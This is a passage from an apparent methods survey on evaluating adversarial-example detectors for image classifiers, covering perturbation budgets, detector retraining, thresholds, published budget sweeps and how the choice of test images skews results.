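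Keeping the step size constant as the budget varies also changes how the attack behaves. With a budget of 1 level, a step of 2 levels takes a pixel value from one limit to the other, so the attack can't make fine adjustments. With a large budget, the attack may not reach the limit. *AED-PADA* (2024) made its training attacks with a budget of 2, using 10 steps of 1 level. With a budget of 16, ten such steps from the original image couldn't move any value by more than 10 levels. Detection would then level off because the attacks had stopped growing.

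Scaling the step size with the budget has a drawback at small budgets. At ε = 1/255, a step of ε/4 is a quarter of a pixel level, so the researcher must round the finished image to whole levels and check that it still fools the classifier.

### Whether to retrain the detector

A researcher sweeping the budget for a supervised detector can train it once, at one budget, or train a new detector at each budget.

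Training the detector once, instead of retraining it for each budget, shows how it performs when an attacker chooses a budget that the developers didn't expect. A detector in use faces this situation because its developers don't know attackers' budgets in advance. Training once also fits the linear model, which assumes a single, unchanging score.

Retraining shows whether attacks of a given size leave traces that a detector can learn. A new detector can specialise in whatever traces remain at 2/255, so its performance may fall more slowly than the model predicts. But developers must know the attacker's budget to train this way, so the results would overestimate performance in use.

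In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a detector at each of several budgets and tested every detector at every budget. Detectors trained at large budgets did poorly on small attacks, while those trained at small budgets did reasonably well on larger ones. The curve for a single detector therefore depends heavily on its training budget. If a detector trained at 8/255 fails at 2/255, the reason may be that it never saw such small changes in training, not that they are undetectable.

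Retraining doesn't guarantee the best detector either. On ten classes of ImageNet, Metzen and colleagues trained a detector on an iterative L2 attack with a budget of 400 on the 0–255 scale, which is about one level per value on a 224×224 image. It did no better than chance. A detector trained at a budget of 1,200 reached 78% accuracy on the same small attacks, so they were detectable. Metzen and colleagues suggest that training at the small budget got stuck in a poor solution. A researcher should therefore also try detectors trained on larger attacks before concluding that small ones are undetectable.

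With four budgets, the full comparison takes four detectors and sixteen tests. Unsupervised detectors avoid the choice, because their training involves no attacks.

A detection threshold chosen on clean images for a 1% false positive rate stays the same at every budget, provided the detector doesn't change. Choosing the most accurate threshold separately for each budget uses information about the attack that wouldn't be available in practice.

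A default threshold can cause the opposite problem. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) trained a detector on FGSM and tested it on a weak version of PGD. The detector scored attacked images higher than clean ones, but nearly all the attacked images fell far below its threshold of 0.5, so it labelled them clean. A threshold of 0.001 would have given over 99% accuracy. The AUROC alone would have hidden this failure, while someone who saw only the accuracy at 0.5 might have concluded that the detector couldn't recognise the attack.

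## What published budget sweeps found

Lorenz and colleagues ran AutoAttack at five budgets, from 8/255 down to 0.5/255, and measured how well their Fourier detector detected the attacked images. They attacked a WideResNet-28-10 classifier trained without any defence against attacks. The images came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet reduced to 32, 64 and 128 pixels a side, and CelebaHQ, a set of celebrity portraits that the classifier sorted by hair colour.

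One version of the detector works on the image's pixels and the other on feature maps, the grids of numbers that the classifier's internal layers produce. Each version can pass its measurements to either logistic regression or a random forest, which gives four detectors in all. Logistic regression multiplies each measurement by a weight and adds up the results, while a random forest takes a vote among many decision trees.

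The study reports F1, which penalizes both misses and false alarms. If a detector catches T attacks, misses M and raises F false alarms, its F1 is 2T/(2T + M + F). With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, a perfect detector scores 100%, random guessing at 50/50 scores about 50%, and a detector that flags everything scores 67%.

### Four detectors on CIFAR-10

| Budget | Pixels, logistic regression | Pixels, random forest | Internal features, logistic regression | Internal features, random forest |
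|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 91.8 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 96.8 |
| 4/255 | 83.4 | 92.3 | 91.0 | 88.8 |
| 2/255 | 69.3 | 82.4 | 83.6 | 79.0 |
| 1/255 | 57.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 | 62.8 |

Every detector gets worse each time the budget halves. At 8/255 all four look good, and at 1/255 none would be much use.

The ranking of the detectors also changes with the budget. With a random forest, the pixel version does as well as the internal-feature version at 8/255 and better at the three smaller budgets, so a study that tested only 8/255 would have missed this difference. With logistic regression, internal features win at every budget, by 6 to 14 points. Of the four combinations, internal features with logistic regression do best at 8/255 and 2/255, while pixels with a random forest do best at 4/255 and 1/255.

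Some of those differences are too small to trust. The miss rates in this part of the study are multiples of a third of a percentage point, so each test probably used 300 attacked images. The winner never leads by more than 1.3 points, a margin that a few images could reverse. The gap between the two random forests at 1/255 is more convincing, since the pixel version missed 79 of the 300 attacks and the internal version missed 100.

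The pixel version's lead did not hold on other images. On ImageNet at 32 pixels, the random forest on pixels fell to an F1 of 55.5 at a budget of 2/255, close to guessing, while the random forest on internal features still reached 94.3. On CIFAR-100, the internal-feature version was slightly ahead at all five budgets.

Internal features may hold up better because a change too faint to find among the pixels must still grow large enough inside the classifier to alter the label. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) measured this growth by comparing clean images with altered copies, layer by layer, for 12 combinations of dataset and classifier. In 88% of attacked copies, the difference grew at some layer by more than a limit set from harmless alterations such as crops and flips. Only 4% of harmlessly altered copies exceeded that limit. This doesn't explain why pixels did better on CIFAR-10 with a random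 forest, and Lorenz and colleagues don't explain it either.

### Did the detectors see each budget in training?

Lorenz and colleagues don't say whether they trained a new detector for each budget, but their results indicate that they did, because the false positive rate changes with the budget. This rate can be calculated from F1 and the miss rate, assuming equal numbers of clean and attacked images. For the random forest on internal features, the false positive rates on CIFAR-10 are about 6%, 22%, 29%, 46% and 47% as the budget falls from 8/255 to 0.5/255.

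The detectors were almost certainly retrained for each budget. A single detector with a fixed threshold would raise false alarms at roughly the same rate throughout, because clean images don't depend on the budget. Instead, the false positive rate more than tripled between 8/255 and 4/255. The choice of images can't explain this early rise, because AutoAttack fooled the classifier on every image at both budgets.

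The sweep therefore shows how well a detector can do when its developers know the attacker's budget.

### The most dangerous budget

The false positive rates also matter for the study's main measure, the attack success rate under detection, which is the share of attempts that fool the classifier and go undetected. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on 94.4% of images and the random forest on internal features missed 16.0% of the attacks, so the rate was 15.1%.

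The last column below estimates the detector's results if its false positive rate had stayed at 6% throughout. Each estimate comes from converting the pair of error rates to a d′, assuming that the detector's scores for clean and adversarial images follow bell curves of equal width, and then moving the threshold to give a 6% false positive rate.

| Budget | Attack success | Attacks missed | False positive rate (calculated) | Success under detection | Estimate at 6% false positives |
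|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 100% | 0.33% | 6% | 0.33% | 0.3% |
| 4/255 | 100% | 2.67% | 22% | 2.67% | 12% |
| 2/255 | 94.4% | 16.0% | 29% | 15.1% | 46% |
| 1/255 | 56.4% | 33.3% | 46% | 18.8% | 47% |
| 0.5/255 | 23.1% | 51.0% | 47% | 11.8% | 22% |

As expected, the published attack success rates peak at an intermediate budget, 1/255. An attacker would succeed more than fifty times as often at 1/255 as at the standard 8/255.

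Even so, 18.8% understates the danger, because the detector was also flagging nearly half of all clean images, which few people would accept. At a false positive rate of 6%, which is still high, an estimated 46% to 47% of attempts would get through at either 1/255 or 2/255. This estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption, so the one-point difference is not meaningful, but a moderate error in the assumption should not change the overall result.

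The same conversion gives d′ values of about 4.2, 2.7, 1.6, 0.5 and 0.1. When the budget falls by a factor of four, from 8/255 to 2/255, d′ falls by a factor of only 2.7, as one would hope from detectors retrained at each budget. Below 2/255, d′ falls faster than the budget.

The peak isn't always at 1/255. The next table gives the published success rates under detection, in per cent, for the random forest on internal features. The numbers after ImageNet and CelebaHQ are image widths in pixels.

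| Budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-32 | ImageNet-64 | CelebaHQ-32 | CelebaHQ-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 9.7 | 0.0 |
| 4/255 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 29.2 | 4.7 |
| 2/255 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| 1/255 | 18.8 | 14.5 | 6.3 | 5.7 | 13.3 | 30.3 |
| 0.5/255 | 11.8 | 14.4 | 17.0 | 24.3 | 6.3 | 15.5 |

The location of the peak depends largely on the budget at which the attack starts to fail. On CelebaHQ-32, AutoAttack fooled the classifier on 99% of images at 4/255 but only 68% at 2/255 and 28% at 1/255, so reducing the budget further soon stopped helping the attacker. On ImageNet-64, it still succeeded on 98% of images at 0.5/255, so the attacker lost almost nothing by using a smaller budget, and the success rate under detection was still rising as the budget shrank when the sweep ended.

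The results in the last row apply only to an attacker who can feed numbers directly into the classifier, because an ordinary image file can't store a change of half a level.

### Larger images

Lorenz and colleagues' detector catches FGSM, BIM, PGD and AutoAttack more easily on larger images. The table gives F1 scores on ImageNet for the random forest that uses pixels, with AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

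| Attack | 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 128 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 90.2 | 92.6 | 92.9 |
| BIM | 78.7 | 84.3 | 91.4 |
| PGD | 78.8 | 82.6 | 90.8 |
| AutoAttack | 79.8 | 81.4 | 85.5 |
| DeepFool | 48.5 | 50.8 | 49.2 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 50.8 | 51.9 | 54.0 |

On ImageNet, the improvement is clearest with the pixel version, because the internal version already scores above 98 on those four attacks at every size.

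Lorenz and colleagues conclude that results on small images such as CIFAR-10 don't generalise well to larger ones. Their budget sweep suggests that the benefit of larger images also depends on the budget and the dataset. On CelebaHQ, going from 32 to 64 pixels raised the F1 of the random forest on internal features from 71 to 95 at 4/255, and from 56 to 74 at 2/255. On ImageNet, the same increase made almost no difference at 2/255 or 1/255, and at 0.5/255 it made detection worse, with misses rising from 18% to 25%.

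### DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

The bottom two rows of that table stay near 50 at every size. The other detectors in the study did little better against these minimum-norm attacks. The random forest on internal features scored 52.3 for DeepFool and 54.5 for Carlini-Wagner on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.8 for AutoAttack at 8/255. Logistic regression on internal features produced one of the few results clearly above chance, an F1 of 63.6 for DeepFool on CelebaHQ-32. It caught 64% of attacks but also flagged about 38% of clean images.

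DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner are probably harder to detect than AutoAttack largely because they change images less. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack was just as hard to detect with a budget of 0.5/255, but it then fooled the classifier on only 23% of images, while DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner succeeded on all of them. A fixed budget large enough for the most resistant image is larger than necessary for most others. DeepFool adjusts the change to each image, so it can keep changes small without succeeding on fewer images.

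These results support Lorenz and colleagues' argument that AutoAttack is a poor test of a defended system, even at the budget that most favors the attacker. On CIFAR-10, 47% of DeepFool attacks and 41% of Carlini-Wagner attacks got past the random forest on internal features, compared with at most 18.8% of AutoAttack attacks. A detector that can't tell DeepFool's images from clean ones would miss about 94% of them at a 6% false positive rate, roughly double AutoAttack's estimated peak.

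The success rate under detection can mislead when a study reports it alone. On CIFAR-100, the random forest on pixels missed only 10.3% of Carlini-Wagner attacks. Combined with its F1 of 64.2, this implies that it also flagged about 90% of clean images, so it could not tell clean images from adversarial ones.

### A lead that shrinks and grows

Changing the perturbation budget can widen or narrow the gap between two detectors even when the same one stays ahead. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector built from four small neural networks. Each network's only input is the classifier's logits, the raw outputs (one per class) from which the classifier calculates probabilities. Each was trained on PGD attacks made with a different loss function, at an L∞ budget of 0.125, or about 32/255. For every image,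 the method weights the four networks to limit the worst-case error.

The comparison detector, NSS, detects departures from the statistics of natural photographs and was trained on PGD at about 8/255. One of the tests varied the L1 budget of PGD on CIFAR-10, which limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes to an image. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, an L1 budget of 5 changes each value by about 0.4 levels, and a budget of 40 by about 3.3. The table gives AUROC in per cent for attacks that use the ordinary classification loss.

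| L1 budget | Combined detector | NSS | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.2 | 49.9 | 16.3 |
| 10 | 62.6 | 56.9 | 5.7 |
| 15 | 74.2 | 63.1 | 11.1 |
| 20 | 86.8 | 68.5 | 18.3 |
| 25 | 93.9 | 73.1 | 20.8 |
| 30 | 97.1 | 77.1 | 20.0 |
| 40 | 98.9 | 83.5 | 15.4 |

Someone who tested only a budget of 10 would correctly report an improvement of 6 points, while someone who tested only 25 would correctly report 21 points.

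NSS improves steadily as the budget grows, but the combined detector gets worse between budgets of 5 and 10 before it improves. The combined detector also gets worse before improving under an L2 limit, where its AUROC falls from 67.9 at a budget of 0.125 to 62.3 at 0.25, then rises to 98.9 at 1.

The likely reason is that the networks receive only logits as input. A very small attack that succeeds leaves the image just past the decision boundary, so the classifier has little confidence in its label and its logits look unusual. A large attack makes the classifier extremely confident in the wrong label, as the attacks in training did. At some intermediate attack size, the classifier is about as confident as it is on a clean photograph, so the logits offer little evidence of an attack. Dropping failed attacks, as Granese and colleagues did, may add to the effect, because the attacks that succeed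 at tiny budgets come mostly from images that were already close to the boundary.

Another of their tests fits this explanation. They repeated the L1 sweep with a loss function that pushes the classifier's probabilities to be as even as possible at every budget. The combined detector then reached 80.7 at a budget of 5, and its score rose at every step of the sweep.

Detection also depends on the budget used to train the detector. Granese and colleagues retrained the four networks at budgets from about 8/255 to 128/255 and used a harder version of the test, in which a detector must catch several attacked versions of an image to get credit for any of them. Against L1 attacks with a budget of 5, networks trained at 8/255 reached an AUROC of 69.7, while those trained at 128/255 did no better than chance. This again suggests that networks trained on large attacks learn to detect overconfidence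 and miss the undecided cases.

Training at the perturbation budget used in testing wasn't always best, as Metzen and colleagues had also found. Against L∞ attacks at 8/255, networks trained at 8/255 scored 67.2, while those trained at 32/255 scored 82.3.

### When the lead changes hands

On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, which detector performed best depended on the perturbation budget. The table shows results from the same harder test, in which FGSM, BIM and PGD were all subject to an L∞ limit.

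| Budget | Combined detector | NSS |
|---|---|---|
| about 8/255 | 81.4 | 86.3 |
| about 16/255 | 89.1 | 88.9 |
| about 64/255 | 92.3 | 51.6 |
| about 128/255 | 92.9 | 46.7 |

NSS performs better than the combined detector at 8/255, the same at 16/255, and no better than chance at 64/255. On SVHN, NSS was trained at 16/255, and Granese and colleagues point out that it does well on attacks similar in size and norm to those it trained on. The combined detector was trained at 64/255. Each detector therefore did best near or above its training budget, and a comparison at a single budget could have favoured either one.

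NSS also detected very large attacks on CIFAR-10 poorly, even when tested against one attack at a time. Against FGSM with one of the alternative loss functions, its AUROC fell from 99.6 at 16/255 to 84.9 at 128/255. To catch 95% of the attacked images at the larger budget, it would have had to flag every clean image, so it must have scored some attacked images as more natural than any clean one. The practical risk is small because a change of 128 levels is obvious to anyone looking at the picture, but the result shows that a detector trained on faint noise may not recognise heavy noise.

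In the same study, NSS scored 96.0 on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, 9.4 at 32/255 and 97.3 at 64/255. The drop at 32/255 comes from a different set of attacks, not from the change in budget. That set included Square Attack, which the sets at 16/255 and 64/255 left out, and NSS scores 9.4 against Square Attack alone.

### Scores that get worse as the attack grows

The budget has opposite effects on the two scores in *A Few Large Shifts*. Recovery Testing generally improves as the budget grows. It uses small networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct the classifier's earlier layers from its last internal layer. An attack can disturb the usual relationship between layers, which makes the reconstructions worse. The score is high when the errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. Attacks with larger budgets tend to disturb that relationship more, which would raise the score.

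Logit-layer Testing, whose detection rate often declines as the budget grows, applies mild transformations to the image and compares the resulting change in the prediction with the change in the internal layers. A PGD attack with a large budget lowers the entropy term discussed earlier and probably also makes the prediction more stable under these transformations.

The two scores were already close at the budgets used in the paper's main tests. On CIFAR-10 with PGD at 0.02, about 5 levels on the 0–255 pixel scale, Logit-layer Testing had an AUROC of 98.6 and Recovery Testing had 96.9. If the first score falls and the second rises as the budget grows, a study at a larger budget could easily find that Recovery Testing does better.

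The paper combines the two into a third score, which changed more smoothly with the budget than either part and generally improved. The combined score is the sum of the squared distances of each score from the middle of the clean scores. This may help because unusually low scores then count as suspicious, as unusually high ones do. If a large attack made the classifier so confident that the Logit-layer Testing score fell below that of almost every clean image, the image would pass as safe on that score alone, but its combined score would rise.

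Kumar's 2018 detector had a lower detection rate at larger budgets on CIFAR-10, another exception to the rule that larger attacks are easier to catch.

### Perfect detection, at a price

In the sweeps so far, a smaller budget usually meant more missed attacks. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, describe a detector that misses almost no attacks at any budget they tested, but raises more false alarms as the budget grows.

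The method starts from the classifier's margin, the gap between its highest output and the next highest. If the classifier has a Lipschitz constant L, a change of size ε to the image can change the outputs by at most Lε. To change the label from "cat" to "dog", an attack has to erase cat's lead over dog and then give dog a lead over cat. Under an L2 budget of ε, those two leads can add up to at most √2·L·ε. The attacked image's margin must therefore be below √2·L·ε, so a detector that flags every image with a margin that small will catch every successful attack within the budget.

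The detector's threshold is proportional to the perturbation budget ε. Doubling ε doubles the margin a clean image needs to pass, so the detector rejects more of the same clean images.

Zhang and colleagues tested this rule with CIFAR-10 images on SortNet, a network designed to have a known Lipschitz constant. The detection rate was 100% at every budget, as the proof requires. The false positive rate rose from 10.5% at an L2 budget of 0.1 to 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0.

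For ordinary classifiers, the known upper limits on L are far too large to be useful. The simpler of the paper's two practical detectors estimates L separately for each image by running a short attack of size at most ε and measuring how far the margin drops. If q is the image's margin and q′ is the margin of the same label after the detector's attack (negative if another label has overtaken it), the estimate is L′ = (q − q′)/(√2·ε). The detector flags the image if q + q′ ≤ √2·L′·ε. Substituting the estimate into this rule gives q + q′ ≤ q − q′, which simplifies to q′ ≤ 0.

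The detector attacks each image using the announced budget ε and flags it if the label changes or the top two labels tie. The source of an attacked image always lies within distance ε and has a different label. The detector's attack nearly always finds the source or another such image, so the detector misses few attacked images. A clean image causes a false alarm whenever it is vulnerable to an attack of size ε, so the false positive rate is the success rate of the detector's attack on clean images.

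Results on CIFAR-10 with VGG16, a standard classifier, follow this pattern. The table compares the simpler detector with ContraNet, a reconstruction detector, on BIM attacks under an L2 limit.

| L2 budget | Zhang and colleagues: detection rate | Zhang and colleagues: false positive rate | ContraNet: detection rate | ContraNet: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 15.3% | 87.0% | 9.0% |
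| 0.1 | 100% | 29.5% | 87.8% | 9.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 74.8% | 74.6% | 9.0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 92.7% | 85.0% | 9.0% |

One detector catches every attack at a budget of 0.5, a common choice for CIFAR-10, but this is unimpressive because it also rejects 93% of clean images. Zhang and colleagues make the same point and suggest budgets of 0.1 or less as the practical range for this classifier. ContraNet's false positive rate is fixed, so only its detection rate varies with the budget. That rate drops at 0.3 and recovers at 0.5 for no obvious reason.

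Zhang and colleagues made VGG16 harder to attack by retraining it on attacked images, which reduced false alarms, as expected. For their more elaborate detector, the false positive rate at 0.5 fell from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks.

With the simpler detector and a ResNet-50 classifier, the false positive rates on ImageNet are much lower, at 34.4% for a budget of 0.5 and 54.8% for a budget of 1.0. The same L2 budget allows a much smaller change per value on a larger image, so the lower rates don't show that the method works better on full-size photographs.

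The last comparison is between the more elaborate detector and A²D, on ImageNet with a different classifier, ViT-B/16. A²D also attacks each image, but it measures how large an attack it needs to change the label and compares that size with a fixed threshold. Its false positive rate stays at 11.2%.

| L2 budget | Zhang and colleagues: detection rate | Zhang and colleagues: false positive rate | A²D: detection rate |
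|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% | 89.5% |
| 0.3 | 99.0% | 8.2% | 90.3% |
| 0.5 | 99.0% | 15.4% | 90.3% |
| 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% | 93.1% |

At perturbation budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, Zhang and colleagues' detector is better than A²D because it catches more attacks and raises fewer false alarms. At 0.5 and 1.0, it catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms, so the published rates don't show which detector better separates adversarial images from clean ones. To find out, one would need to test both with thresholds set to give the same false positive rate.

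## Choosing the test images

Zhang and colleagues' detector raises a false alarm on any clean photograph whose label a small attack could change, so its false positive rate depends on which photographs are tested. Results for other detectors also depend on the photographs, but for different reasons, such as how close a photograph lies to a decision boundary, how much texture it contains, how much of it is pure black or white, and how heavily it was compressed.

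### Distance from the decision boundary

The distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary determines whether an attack with a fixed budget can succeed and how much a minimum-norm attack changes the image. Suppose one photograph lies 0.5/255 from the boundary and another lies 3/255 away. DeepFool changes the second about six times as much as the first, so a detector that looks for noise will detect the second attack much more easily. PGD at 8/255 fools the classifier on both and adds about the same amount of noise to each, so the same detector will detect both attacks about equally easily.

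Detectors that measure the classifier's uncertainty can raise false alarms on clean photographs near a decision boundary, because the classifier is already uncertain about them.

The size of the change needed to fool a classifier also differs between datasets. *Detecting Adversarial Image Examples in Deep Networks with Adaptive Noise Reduction* (2017) compared a colour photograph with a handwritten digit. A very small change to the photograph fooled the classifier, but the change to the digit had to be at least 50 times larger.

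### Texture and noise

An image's detail determines its clean score on any detector that looks for fine noise. PGD at 16/255 raised the peppers photograph's score on Corbino's detector by 0.0216. Suppose PGD adds the same amount to the scores of two other photographs of similar brightness, whose clean scores are invented for this example.

| Photograph | Clean score | Attacked score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
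| Clear sky | 0.005 | 0.027 | 5.3 |
| Peppers | 0.023 | 0.045 | 1.9 |
| Gravel | 0.100 | 0.122 | 1.2 |

The attack is equally strong in all three cases, but the ratio ranges from 1.2 to 5.3. No single threshold works for all three images, because clean gravel scores higher than attacked sky or attacked peppers. Testing the detector only on the sky would make it look excellent.

Detectors can be designed to allow for this. The 2017 noise-reduction method uses each image's entropy to estimate its complexity and adjusts its filtering to match. *FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a small classifier 51 measurements of each image, including its edge density, its average texture and the strength of its finest detail. In principle, such a classifier could learn that strong fine detail is normal in a picture full of edges, but whether it does depends on how varied its training images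 are.

Camera noise causes similar trouble because it resembles an attack more closely than gravel does. A photograph taken in poor light already varies randomly in every pixel, and a faint attack adds only a little more variation.

People also notice changes more easily in smooth areas. Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues (2025), in *VIP*, attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs to hide objects from models that describe images, and observed that the changes were most visible in flat regions and least visible in textured ones. This result concerns visibility rather than detection scores. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) is more relevant to detection. It describes a way to magnify the fine variation in a single image, which can reveal an attack without the original because neighboring pixels in natural images are mostly similar. It also introduces an attack whose changes are smooth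 in flat areas and noisy only in textured ones, which suggests that deliberately using texture can help an attacker avoid detection.

### Pixels already at black or white

Attack programs keep every pixel value between 0 and 255, so a value of 0 can rise but not fall. An attack that tries to raise about half the values and lower the rest can change only about half of those in a pure black area. If 40% of a photograph's values are at 0 or 255, such an attack leaves about a fifth of all its values unchanged.

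The L2 norm of the change then falls by about 11%, from ε√n to ε√(0.8n). For a 224×224 colour image at 8/255, it drops from 12.2 to 10.9. The L∞ norm is still 8/255, so the difference does not appear in a study that reports only the L∞ budget.

A score based on neighbouring pixels falls further. If two neighbours each move up or down by ε at random, the squared difference between their changes averages 2ε². In a black area, each pixel stays at 0 or rises to ε, and the average is ε²/2. With 40% of the picture in black or white areas, the attack adds about 30% less to the sum of squared differences in Corbino's score.

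However, the attack may be no harder to find. Pure black areas have no detail, so a detector that examined them separately could easily spot the new speckles.

### Compression and resizing

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which tends to lower a photograph's clean score on a noise-based detector. But heavy compression can raise the score by creating visible edges between the small blocks that JPEG divides a picture into. Enlarging a photograph makes neighbouring pixels more alike, and shrinking it brings edges closer together.

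Compressing or shrinking an image after the attack removes part of the attacker's change, but doing so beforehand does not. Clean and attacked copies should go through the same processing steps in the same order. If only the attacked copies go through JPEG compression a second time, a supervised detector may learn to recognise double compression instead of attacks.

### How much source images affect attacks

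The largest study of source images is *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021), by Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues. They counted how many ImageNet images earlier studies had used, and 1,000 seemed to be the most common number. Most of those studies treated all correctly classified images as equally good.

To test this assumption, they used seven classifiers: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-B and ViT-L. They kept the 19,025 images that all seven classified correctly, about 38% of ImageNet's validation set. This filter removes many of the images closest to a decision boundary, so the rest are probably harder to attack than ImageNet as a whole.

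They then attacked every image with PGD, Carlini-Wagner and MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that carries some of each step's direction into the next. PGD and MI-FGSM had a budget of 38/255. The study measured transfer, where an attack made on one classifier also fools another. Across the 42 ordered pairs of seven classifiers, the three attacks produced 825,005 images that transferred.

Ozbulak and colleagues found that 9,615 images, or about half, could change class without any attack. Adding either of two kinds of random noise, or making the image uniformly lighter or darker, changed the label given by at least one of seven classifiers. They call these images fragile, but their definition is broad. One changed label in several attempts was enough, and the alterations could be as large as 38 levels. Far fewer images would be fragile if the alterations were limited to 1/255.

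#### Random draws of 1,000 images

They then drew 1,000 images at random, calculated the transfer success rate and the average size of the change, and repeated this 10,000 times. The highest and lowest draws differed by up to 12.5 percentage points in transfer success, 1.01 in average L2 change and 0.03 in average L∞ change. The L∞ difference is about 8/255, which is RobustBench's entire L∞ budget for CIFAR-10. One comparison in the supplement has a wider range of success rates, from 41.2% to 54.8%.

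Most of the variation in these success rates is ordinary sampling error. If the true rate is 48%, a random draw of 1,000 images from this collection has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so 95% of draws fall within about 3 points of the true rate. The highest and lowest rates among 10,000 draws should differ by nearly eight standard errors, or about 12 points. Two research groups that each drew 1,000 images at random would usually get success rates within about 4 points of each other.

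#### Results by classifier confidence

Non-random choices can have a much larger effect. Ozbulak and colleagues ranked the images by the ratio of the classifier's second-highest probability to its highest. A low ratio means that the classifier strongly prefers one label. The table shows the average transfer success of PGD as a percentage.

| Attack made on → tested on | All images | Most confident tenth | Least confident tenth |
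|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L → AlexNet | 34.2 | 1.7 | 88.2 |
| AlexNet → SqueezeNet | 47.8 | 5.6 | 94.0 |
| DenseNet-121 → VGG-16 | 33.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| DenseNet-121 → ResNet-50 | 29.4 | 7.4 | 69.2 |
| ResNet-50 → DenseNet-121 | 27.7 | 5.4 | 73.2 |
| ViT-L → ViT-B | 67.2 | 52.6 | 86.0 |
| ViT-B → ViT-L | 44.7 | 27.5 | 72.8 |

With the same attack, budget and classifiers, the transfer success rate from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 is 5.4% on one tenth of the images and 73.2% on another tenth. The difference is smaller for MI-FGSM, which transfers far more often. Its rates for the same pair are 51.7% and 83.5%.

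#### What follows for detection

Ozbulak and colleagues measured attacks and did not run a detector. They left the effect on defences to future work, although they expect that attackers could use fragile images to get around defences.

For each image, they saved the smallest successful change they found, which was smaller for the images on which the classifier was least confident. For PGD from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, the L2 change averaged 7.88 for the tenth of images with the highest confidence and 5.11 for the tenth with the lowest. If a detector's score shifts in proportion to the size of the change, a d′ of 3 on the first group would become about 1.9 on the second, and the AUROC would fall from 0.98 to 0.92.

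That estimate applies only when the attack stops at the smallest change that works. If every attack uses the full budget, the changes will be about the same size in both groups. The transfer rates also don't apply to most detection studies, because an attacker with full access to the classifier would succeed on nearly every image at a budget of 38/255.

### Keeping only successful attacks

Granese and colleagues discard failed attacks. This makes sense at a single budget, because those attacks do no harm, but in a budget sweep it changes which images are tested from one budget to the next.

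Suppose a study has 200 fragile images and 800 sturdy ones. At 1/255, the attack succeeds on 180 of the fragile images and 80 of the sturdy ones, so fragile images make up 69% of the 260 that remain. At 8/255, it succeeds on every image, and the fragile ones make up only 20%.

This alone can make the detection curve slope. Suppose the detector catches 30% of attacked fragile images and 70% of attacked sturdy ones at both budgets.

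| Budget | Fragile images kept | Sturdy images kept | Fragile share | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 200 | 800 | 20% | 62% |
| 1/255 | 180 | 80 | 69% | 42% |

The detection rate appears to fall by 20 points as the budget shrinks, even though the budget has no effect on detection within either group. If fragile images were easier to detect, the same selection could hide a real decline.

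The researcher can avoid this problem by using the same images at every budget. In this example, the researcher could calculate the detection rate at both 1/255 and 8/255 for the 260 images on which the attack succeeds at 1/255. The rate would be 42% at both budgets, which correctly shows no effect. These 260 images don't represent the whole collection, so the study should also report results for all 1,000 images at each budget, including failed attacks. Both calculations are easy if the researcher records the detection score and whether the attack succeeded for every image at every budget.

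The choice of test images also affects the reported average perturbation size. When Ozbulak and colleagues tested Carlini-Wagner attacks from ViT-L to AlexNet on the most confident tenth of images, none transferred, so there is no average to report. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, only 1.2% of attacks on the most confident tenth transferred, so the average covers about 23 of 1,904 images, probably the ones that were easiest to attack.

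Discarding failures can also make a comparison of two attacks unfair. Brachemi Meftah and colleagues compared how well their attack and an earlier one preserved the rest of a picture's content, but they scored each attack only on the images where it had hidden the target object. For one model, those were about 895 of the 1,000 images for their own attack and 659 for the other. A fairer comparison would also give results for the images on which both succeeded.

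### Evidence from hidden-message detection

The best source of direct evidence on how image content affects detection scores is steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images. Hiding a message slightly changes the image, and a detector has to separate altered images from unaltered ones. *Detecting Adversarial Examples* drew the connection to adversarial examples in 2018, adapting a filter like those in early steganalysis to detect PGD attacks on handwritten digits.

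Giboulot, Bas and colleagues (2022), in *The Cover Source Mismatch Problem in Deep-Learning Steganalysis*, tested smooth and textured photographs separately. All the photographs came from the same camera model, and every altered image carried the same amount of hidden data relative to its size as a JPEG. They processed each type with either mild sharpening or mild noise removal, which gave four sets, each with 10,000 photographs and an altered copy of every one. They trained a separate neural network on 70% of each set. They reported the average of the false alarm rate and the miss rate at the best threshold, so guessing gives 50%.

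| Processing | Error on textured images | Error on smooth images |
|---|---|---|
| Mild sharpening | 29.3% | 7.0% |
| Mild noise removal | 3.4% | 0.5% |

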